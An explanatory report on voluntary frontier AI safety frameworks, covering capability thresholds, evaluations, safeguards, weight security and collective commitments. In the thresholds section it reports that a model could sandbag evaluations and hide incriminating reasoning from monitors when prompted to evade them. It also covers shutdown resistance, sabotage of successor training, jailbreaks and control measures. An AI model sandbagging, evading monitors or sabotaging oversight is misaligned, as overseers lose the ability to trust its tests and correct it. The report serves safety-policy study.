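# Voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks and the move from unilateral to collective commitments

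## What a frontier AI safety framework is and how the practice began

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will look for severe risks in those models and what it will do about any it finds. A typical framework names dangerous abilities that a model might acquire, describes tests for them, and lists the protections the company must have ready before it builds or releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven more companies had followed by the end of 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union have since made parts of the practice compulsory.

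A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. Such models are general-purpose, so the same system can write software, answer questions about virology and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers can forecast fairly well that more computing power will produce a better model, but not which new skills it will have. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), who runs Anthropic, compared the situation to a car industry in which any new car might have a dangerous power that nobody had designed. He used the comparison to argue for testing models at regular intervals as they grow.

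Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes them in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of AI laws and policies, as the parameters that scale the signals passing between a network's neurons and so determine how an input becomes an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief with the weights can train the refusals away. Publishing the weights lets anyone do the same. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make openly released models resist harmful modification. A filter on a chatbot therefore protects the public only while the weights stay with the company that runs the filter.

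### The harms in view

The frameworks leave most everyday harms, such as bias or misinformation, to other policies. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) confined itself to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which a model directly causes and which would not have happened without it. (California's 2025 law sets the bar much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from one incident.)

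*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveys twelve frameworks and identifies three dangers that most of them address. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The first danger is help with biological weapons, and often chemical ones too. The usual worry is that a model could guide a novice through work that would otherwise require a scarce human expert. The second is cyberattack, where a model finds unknown flaws in software or automates an attack on critical infrastructure. The third is automated AI research. It harms nobody directly, but if models take over the work of AI researchers, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards or maintain oversight.

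Frameworks are less consistent in how they treat loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct it or shut it down. Google DeepMind included an exploratory approach to this risk in version 3.0 of its framework, based on whether a model can reason well enough about its own situation to undermine human control. OpenAI listed related abilities in version 2 of its framework, such as a model's ability to sabotage safeguards or to copy itself and resist shutdown, but only as subjects for research. Meta's framework covered cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks and had no separate category for loss of control.

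### If-then commitments

The central part of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place or will not proceed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer the model only in ways that make a determined person reliably fail to get such advice, and may store the weights only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear, before the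 model reaches the tripwire.

Part of the appeal of these frameworks is political. People who expect a dangerous model next year and people who never expect one can sign the same conditional promise, because the second group thinks it will require little beyond some testing. METR made the same argument when it introduced the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), but said it depends on the evaluations being accurate enough. That is hard to ensure, because nobody can run the decisive experiment of giving novices a model and some laboratory equipment to see whether they produce a weapon. Developers rely on easier tests, and a model may do better or worse on those than in the real world. Some early readers worried instead that conditional pauses would be seen as an adequate substitute for regulation or for an immediate global halt. A month after publication, METR edited its text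 to deny that it meant either.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model, if suitably equipped, could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework, so it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-August that a rewrite was under way. A developer that sets both the threshold and the safeguards it triggers can also change them, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework when a model was about to meet the threshold.

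### From one policy to twelve

The idea came from METR, which in 2023 still went by the name ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center. Its researchers, with Paul Christiano, the center's founder, as the main intellectual source, had been advising companies on what they called responsible scaling. A responsible scaling policy was to state what level of capability a developer could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on. METR wanted five things in it:

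- limits, meaning the observations that would show it was unsafe to continue
- the protections needed to contain the risk
- evaluations that would catch early warning signs
- a planned response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders could check whether the company was doing what it had promised and criticise changes to the policy

Later frameworks keep roughly this anatomy, usually under the names of thresholds, safeguards, evaluations, a rule for deciding whether to proceed, and governance.

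Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation appeared, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. Anthropic based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) was for plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered Claude 2 and, in Anthropic's view, the other leading models of the day. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model, which it compared to building an airplane while flying it. Its central promise was to pause training or delay release whenever it was able to build models but not yet able to meet the safety standard for them.

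OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical in four categories of risk. After safeguards, a model had to score "medium" or below for OpenAI to release it, and "high" or below for OpenAI to develop it further. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" and offered a range of safeguards. Unlike the other two companies, Google did not yet fix which safeguards went with which level, but left that to be decided case by case, as the Carnegie Endowment primer notes.

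These were still the only detailed policies in August 2024, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared them. By then sixteen companies had promised at the AI Seoul Summit to write one, and most of the growth in the number of policies came as they began to do so. Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia brought the total to twelve, and Bengio and colleagues date more than half of the twelve announcements to 2025. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, still listed no framework for six organisations that had accepted the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

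### What most frameworks contain, and where they differ

METR's 2025 survey is the best single guide to the contents. It covers nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Absent from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
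| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | – |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | – |

All twelve companies promise safeguards on the models they release, some form of oversight, and updates to their policies. Fewer make promises that would be expensive or awkward to keep. Eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit to testing models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities. The lack of a testing commitment from the other five is serious because a company that tests a model half-heartedly may not discover that the model has crossed any of its thresholds.

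A tick in the table also gives little indication of how strong a commitment is. xAI sets numerical limits, such as requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, but its limit on a test of honesty allows a model to lie in almost half of cases. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, which it defends as more flexible while the science is still developing. For models at its critical level, Meta promises protection against theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", a qualification that could exempt it from much of the promise. Cohere and Nvidia pay more attention to the risks of particular uses, and Cohere lists insecure code and discriminatory outputs as risks alongside malicious use.

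Outside reviewers have been lukewarm about these frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found that the field has no clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable or for linking a capability to a level of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credited five leading companies with fuller frameworks but said these had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides.

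The survey describes the documents as they stood in December 2025, and all three of the original companies have since revised theirs or begun to. Anthropic's third version, adopted in 2026, withdrew its unilateral promise to pause. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that Google had tightened its security level for three kinds of capability and added tracked tiers below its critical levels. By October, Google was using both sets of levels in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

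### Promises made alone, promises made together, and law

Frameworks also differ in how much a company's promise depends on its rivals. A unilateral commitment holds regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government, described the company's policy as protocols it was "unilaterally adopting". Under a footnote to version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, so a rival's dangerous model could never make Anthropic's own acceptable.

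A competitor-contingent commitment takes effect or lapses depending on what competitors do. METR proposed one from the start. It thought a developer might, in some circumstances, continue building more capable models if the developer believed other companies' progress was creating unacceptable risk and had exhausted every other way of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities openly that its own work was no longer safe.

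A collective commitment is one that developers make together, as the signatories did in Seoul. Google DeepMind pointed to the need for one in version 3.0 of its framework. It recommended a demanding standard of protection against theft for a model able to replace any of Google's own teams of AI researchers, but added that the whole field would have to adopt it. Presumably this is because guarding one company's weights achieves little if a thief can take an equally capable model from another.

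Unlike voluntary commitments, legal duties can't be dropped at a company's discretion. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) treats the two separately. The company published a compliance framework for the California law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. It supported the law partly because companies could no longer quietly abandon their transparency practices as competition intensified. But the law lets developers define their own thresholds, and most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

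METR never expected voluntary promises to be enough. In 2023 it was already asking what would happen if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could, and it acknowledged that such policies might then even increase the risk. How much rivals' behavior matters depends on the promise. A company can test its models and publish the results at modest cost, whatever its rivals do. Safeguards are a heavier burden. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that stopped development could lose its place at the frontier, and the public would be little safer if a competitor built the same model a few months later. This raises the question of which promises a developer can make alone and which it can make only with others.

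## How capability thresholds are defined and tested

Whether a developer makes an if-then commitment alone or with its rivals, someone must be able to tell when the condition has been met. There are roughly three ways to do this. A developer can measure the computing power used to train a model, test what the model can do, or estimate how much harm it is likely to cause. Most frameworks rely mainly on capability tests but include elements of the other two approaches.

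### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers know this figure in advance, and it is hard to dispute. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because two models trained with the same amount can have quite different skills, and better methods keep changing how much skill a given amount produces. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A fixed compute threshold could miss such models.

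Anthropic has used compute mainly to decide when to test. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's October 2024 rules called for a full assessment whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. Effective compute is raw computing power adjusted for gains in training efficiency.

A risk threshold, or outcome threshold, limits the harm itself. For example, a developer might promise to keep the yearly chance that its model contributes to a thousand deaths below one in a million. This kind of threshold is closest to what people care about, and it accounts for factors such as the quality of the safeguards and the number of users. The probability is hard to estimate, though, because there is no track record for catastrophes that have never happened. The frameworks contain only parts of such a threshold. OpenAI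 defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, roughly the scale in Anthropic's first policy, but sets no limit on its probability. Anthropic commits to assessing the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, but gives no figure at which it would stop.

METR defines a capability threshold as the point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. A developer can test for the ability before release, without estimating how many people want to build a weapon or how often they would succeed. This is probably the main reason capability thresholds became the most common kind of threshold. Most developers describe the ability in words. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely much more on benchmark scores, which are easier to check but measure only a proxy for the ability.

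OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria affect which dangers get a threshold. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also removed persuasion, which it considered a problem for society to solve. Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation.

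Capability thresholds also leave out what a model is inclined to do and where people use it. Anthropic tries to cover this with a threshold based partly on use. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of independent action and subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible. A model might meet this description inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors, but not as a consumer chatbot. OpenAI tests a model again when its setting changes, because the earlier assessment may no longer hold if, for example, OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model or publishes its weights.

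### The thresholds of three companies

Anthropic's current thresholds are in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's date from April 2025, and the company was still applying them in September 2026, though its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced in August a broader approach that would extend beyond its existing framework. OpenAI rates a capability "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open an unprecedented new route. The table gives Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as they stood in version 3.0, from September 2025.

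| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Stands in for scarce world-class experts | Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat unaided | No separate level |
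| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Can replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles in pace | High: like a capable mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Substantially faster AI progress, or full automation of any Google AI research team |
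| Misaligned AI | Plausible sabotage by heavily used systems | Research topic only | Reasoning that could let a model undermine human control |

Besides adding its tracked tiers, Google has since merged its misalignment and AI research categories, as noted in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version.

The biological thresholds are similar but differ in detail. Anthropic's threshold applies to a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential. OpenAI's High level requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google's wording in version 3.0 was closer to a risk threshold because it depended on whether the help added expected harm. None of the three thresholds specifies how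 much help is significant or meaningful, so two companies could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

The fixed date in OpenAI's version, like the footnote in Anthropic's first policy, prevents a new model from looking harmless by comparison with a rival's latest one. Anthropic's second threshold, for novel weapons, also has a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

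That second threshold is also the most precise of the biological ones. Anthropic revised it in May 2026 to match the danger it had in mind more closely. It concerns well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programs. A model meets the threshold if it lets such a team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests hundreds), and if the resulting weapon could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

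Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI's Astra would not have crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds through its hacking ability alone.

### From threat model to judgement

A test begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and what steps they would have to take. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the work into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A model that helps with only one stage may be of little use to a novice who would get stuck at the next, so the tests cover all five.

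Domain experts then write evaluations for the stages. Some test whether the model can provide sensitive information, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Others test whether it can use tools, for example to order materials online. OpenAI runs automated versions of such tests on every model its framework covers, because it releases models too often to run slower tests on each one. When it needs more evidence, it carries out what it calls deep dives, which can include attempts by human experts to misuse the model, studies in a real laboratory and assessments by outside organisations.

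The next step is elicitation, or getting the model to show its full ability. A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, but an attacker may find a way around the refusals. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, using its most capable settings and the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). If the company plans to publish the weights, it should also try further training, since outsiders will be able to do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to use the same model.

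Developers also set an early-warning level, a test score that prompts them to look more closely at a model before they are sure it is dangerous. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. If a model scores above them, the company has to decide whether it has crossed the actual capability threshold. A model that scores below them may need no further study. Google DeepMind also bases its process on early-warning evaluations, and says it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level.

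The last step is to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, which the scores don't determine automatically. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and considers how good the tests were. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation.

OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra shows how a company tests a model against a capability threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.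 Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, the model could have been remembering answers. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

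Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

This is strong evidence of unusual ability, but it does not fully match the wording of the threshold. One of the two ways to qualify is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The results in OpenAI's announcement concern one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. Concluding from them that the ability extends to "many" critical systems took judgement, and the conclusion seems reasonable. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued from the same results that the threshold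 had not been met.

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Safety overview*, OpenAI (2026) reported that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being caught when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. OpenAI had little sign that Astra would evade monitoring unprompted, and most of the evidence came from tests that instructed it to. But the finding makes a low score weaker evidence that such a model lacks a capability. High scores are less affected, because a model can't fake success at a task like hacking a browser. OpenAI's framework calls for an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

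### Why developers "could not rule out" a crossing

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them, but said it could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

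Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep a model on the lower ASL-2 safeguards only if it could show that the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It could strengthen the safeguards without first showing that the model was dangerous. While doing so, it would carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need even stronger ones.

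Developers rely on tests that are easier than the real task. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work almost certainly can't guide a novice through it, so developers could easily rule out this danger in early models. A perfect score doesn't show whether a model can guide the novice, who also needs equipment, materials and some manual skill. By 2025 the leading models were doing well enough that developers could no longer argue for safety from low scores, and they had no equally convincing argument to replace it. Studies in which people do real laboratory work with and without a model's help would come closest to an answer, but they are expensive, and slow compared with the pace of releases.

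So "could not rule out" describes the evidence as much as the model. Applying the safeguards anyway seems right given that uncertainty, at least when they are ready and affordable. The same rule would be much harder to follow at a higher threshold, where the safeguards might not exist yet and caution might mean halting development.

The same problem soon arose in assessing models' ability to do AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy two weeks later, and the current version has no threshold for entry-level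 research. Its threshold for misaligned systems partly overlaps with the old one, since it applies as soon as serious sabotage is plausible.

### The end of fixed tests and the sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy was meant to leave less to judgement. The company would specify its evaluations in advance, have its board approve them, and build in a safety buffer. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Anthropic would test again each time effective compute grew fourfold, so a model that narrowly passed one round should still be below the dangerous level at the next, by a factor of about 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

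The buffer requires predicting how a model's abilities will change with six times the effective compute, and Anthropic found that it could not do so with confidence. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed little danger while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Version 2.0 of the policy, released at the same time, replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance.

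The same review also found that one round of tests had finished three days late, and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but a determined attacker would try techniques this simple.

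Anthropic dropped its fixed evaluations because its most accurate tests were changing so often that it was impractical to have the board approve each set beforehand. A list drawn up in advance could also miss a new danger, or raise an alarm at a level of ability that was not worrying. Anthropic instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped its rule of spending 1% of compute on elicitation, and asked its testers to match the effort a real adversary would make.

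These are fair reasons, and continuing to run an outdated test because the policy named it would not make anyone safer. But outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic had run a named test and whether the model had stayed below a stated score. It is much harder for them to check whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold, particularly when the company making that claim also wants to release the model.

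In version 2.0 Anthropic also turned its threshold for autonomous replication, one of the original triggers for ASL-3, into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered called for ASL-3 safeguards. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in neat groups. Anthropic says in its current policy that it can't yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

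### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. Anthropic introduced one in October 2024 and split it in two the following March, with a lower level for entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically faster progress. Only a threshold similar to the higher one remains. It also determines which models Anthropic counts as "highly capable", a label that triggers outside review and several commitments related to competitors.

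There are two ways to meet the threshold. The simpler one is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If the research staff cost $100 million a year, for instance, models that could do all the same work for $500 million a year would qualify. The cost limit excludes models that could do the work but would be too expensive to use at scale. Models can meet this test even if Anthropic keeps all its researchers, because the test concerns the models' capabilities.

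The other way is for AI progress itself to speed up dramatically. Anthropic would have to observe or expect overall AI capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and that even greater acceleration will follow if the trend continues.

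Doubling the rate of progress is a bigger change than it may sound, because progress in AI multiplies. Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9

The effective scale-up in that year is ninefold. Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one:

9 × 9 = 81

A company on this baseline would therefore need an effective scale-up of about 81-fold in a single year, because the factor of nine is squared, not doubled.

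The split between computing power and algorithms makes the test harder still, because automated researchers can improve algorithms fairly directly but can't easily make chip factories deliver sooner. If computing power keeps tripling each year, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27 in the 81-fold increase, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

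Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 because it was ambiguous. Version 3.0 had described AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean doubling the overall progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified that it meant the former. Doubling productivity would fall well short of the threshold. Even if it doubled algorithmic progress, which is optimistic, algorithms would improve ninefold in a year while computing power tripled, for a total gain of 27-fold, or a year and a half of baseline progress.

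The July revision also covered a case in which AI speeds up progress without changing the trend. Suppose that progress without AI's help would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI's contribution kept it at ninefold. AI would then be doubling the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to catch the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate. If the slowdown from other causes keeps cancelling out AI's help, there is a good argument that progress will continue at the same pace.

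That is consistent with the purpose of the threshold, but it overlooks the risk of relying on models for research. In the steady case, the company would depend on its models for half of its progress, and those models would have many opportunities to influence their successors, and perhaps the evidence about whether their successors were safe. Anthropic would have to detect this using its threshold for misaligned systems, or its test of whether models could replace its whole research staff, which does not depend on the pace of progress. The steady pace could also be temporary, because progress would soon accelerate if the other causes of the slowdown went away. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had proved difficult to put into practice, and it has left open the possibility of adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

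OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement would apply if a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, took one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, and if this continued for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, since the acceleration would already have been under way for some time. Its leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which it doesn't define. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on an online forum in 2026, objects that the phrase needs a criterion because models are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It also points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber abilities but not for self-improvement. The critique proposes that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed these thresholds, because the companies have a large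 commercial interest in finding that it has not.

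## How safeguards are specified and how the decision to proceed is made

When a model has crossed a threshold, or its developer can't rule this out, the developer has to put safeguards in place and judge whether they are good enough to proceed. Safeguards fall into three groups: those that stop users from misusing a model, those that stop thieves from copying its weights, and those that stop the model itself from causing harm. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are mostly in the first two groups.

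### Safeguards against misuse

Anthropic designed the ASL-3 safeguards specifically against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The most important are classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block exchanges that appear to help with such a weapon. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training examples from a written set of rules (a "constitution") about what to allow. Anthropic also trained Claude to refuse these requests, so an attacker has to get past both the model and the classifiers.

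A jailbreak is a trick that gets past such defences. The most dangerous kind, a universal jailbreak, works on almost any question and so could help a novice through every stage of building a weapon. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which it still listed as current in December, Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the originals and to keep testing them. Its testers try to break them (red-teaming), outsiders earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks (a bug bounty), and investigators study what real attackers try (threat intelligence).

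Some users have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers would block, such as a vaccine researcher who may need to discuss how a pathogen spreads. Anthropic exempts only certain trusted users. Under its October 2024 rules, a product open to everyone had to withstand intensive red-teaming, whereas internal use, safety testing and trusted customers needed a combination of access controls and monitoring. This seems reasonable, but it requires keeping track of where the classifiers are off.

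### Protecting the weights

The classifiers don't help if someone steals the model's weights and runs it without them. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. The limit works because weights are very large files. If a model takes up one terabyte and the connection lets out at most 10 megabytes a second, copying the whole model would take about 28 hours, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing.

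A security standard also has to specify which attackers it covers. Anthropic aimed ASL-3 mainly at attackers not backed by a government. On 14 May 2025, days before it first applied the standard, the company also excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working under a state's influence. It reasoned that a biological catastrophe was more likely to follow from a universal jailbreak, which could give large numbers of people an unguarded model, than from theft by one of the few employees capable of stealing the model. This reasoning is plausible for novices, whom the threshold concerns. But the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic had changed its mind about the threat or had found the original standard too hard to meet.

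RAND, an American research institute, published a more general scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each security level (SL) on the scale is defined by the strongest kind of attack that a company's defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attack | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempt | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempt by a professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
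| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state hacking agency | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A company at SL4 could protect its weights from an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence service. RAND's general recommendations for securing weights include keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access, hardening the software through which staff use the model, and running a programme against insider threats. RAND also recommends confidential computing, in which hardware keeps the weights encrypted while the model is running. These measures probably burden a developer more by inconveniencing its researchers, who work with the weights every day, than by requiring new equipment.

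Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once models can help create novel biological weapons or automate AI research. For automated research, it thinks developers should also guard against their own staff, including the chief executive. But Anthropic commits itself to less. It promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use, for novel weapons, and "moonshot" research projects on security for automated research.

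According to a summary of its February 2026 announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic cited RAND's view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will require help from national security agencies. This only partly explains why Anthropic stopped short of promising SL4, because RAND was most likely referring to SL5. The security a company needs also depends on its rivals. Anthropic notes that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

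### Safeguards against the model itself

A classifier that looks for questions about pathogens won't detect a coding agent slipping a flaw into the software that trains its successor. To guard against this kind of sabotage, developers try to train the model to behave well, then add controls that should work even if the training has failed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates these controls into blocking interventions and asynchronous monitoring. Blocking interventions stop an action in advance. They include sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, and reviews of code changes before they take effect. Asynchronous monitoring searches records of what models have already done, so it helps only when there is still time to limit the harm.

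The evidence a developer needs also changes as models improve. When sabotage first becomes plausible, Anthropic thinks a fairly simple case based largely on the model's inabilities may be enough. Later the case has to rest on restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive people. Once models can automate research, Anthropic also wants assessors to consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

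### Lists of controls and arguments for safety

A framework can specify a fixed list of controls for each level of danger, or it can require the developer to argue that the risk is contained, whatever controls it uses. Anthropic began with lists, which, like the fixed tests it later dropped, are easy for outsiders to check. With a list, engineers also know what they have to build, and the company can't drop an inconvenient control without publicly changing the policy.

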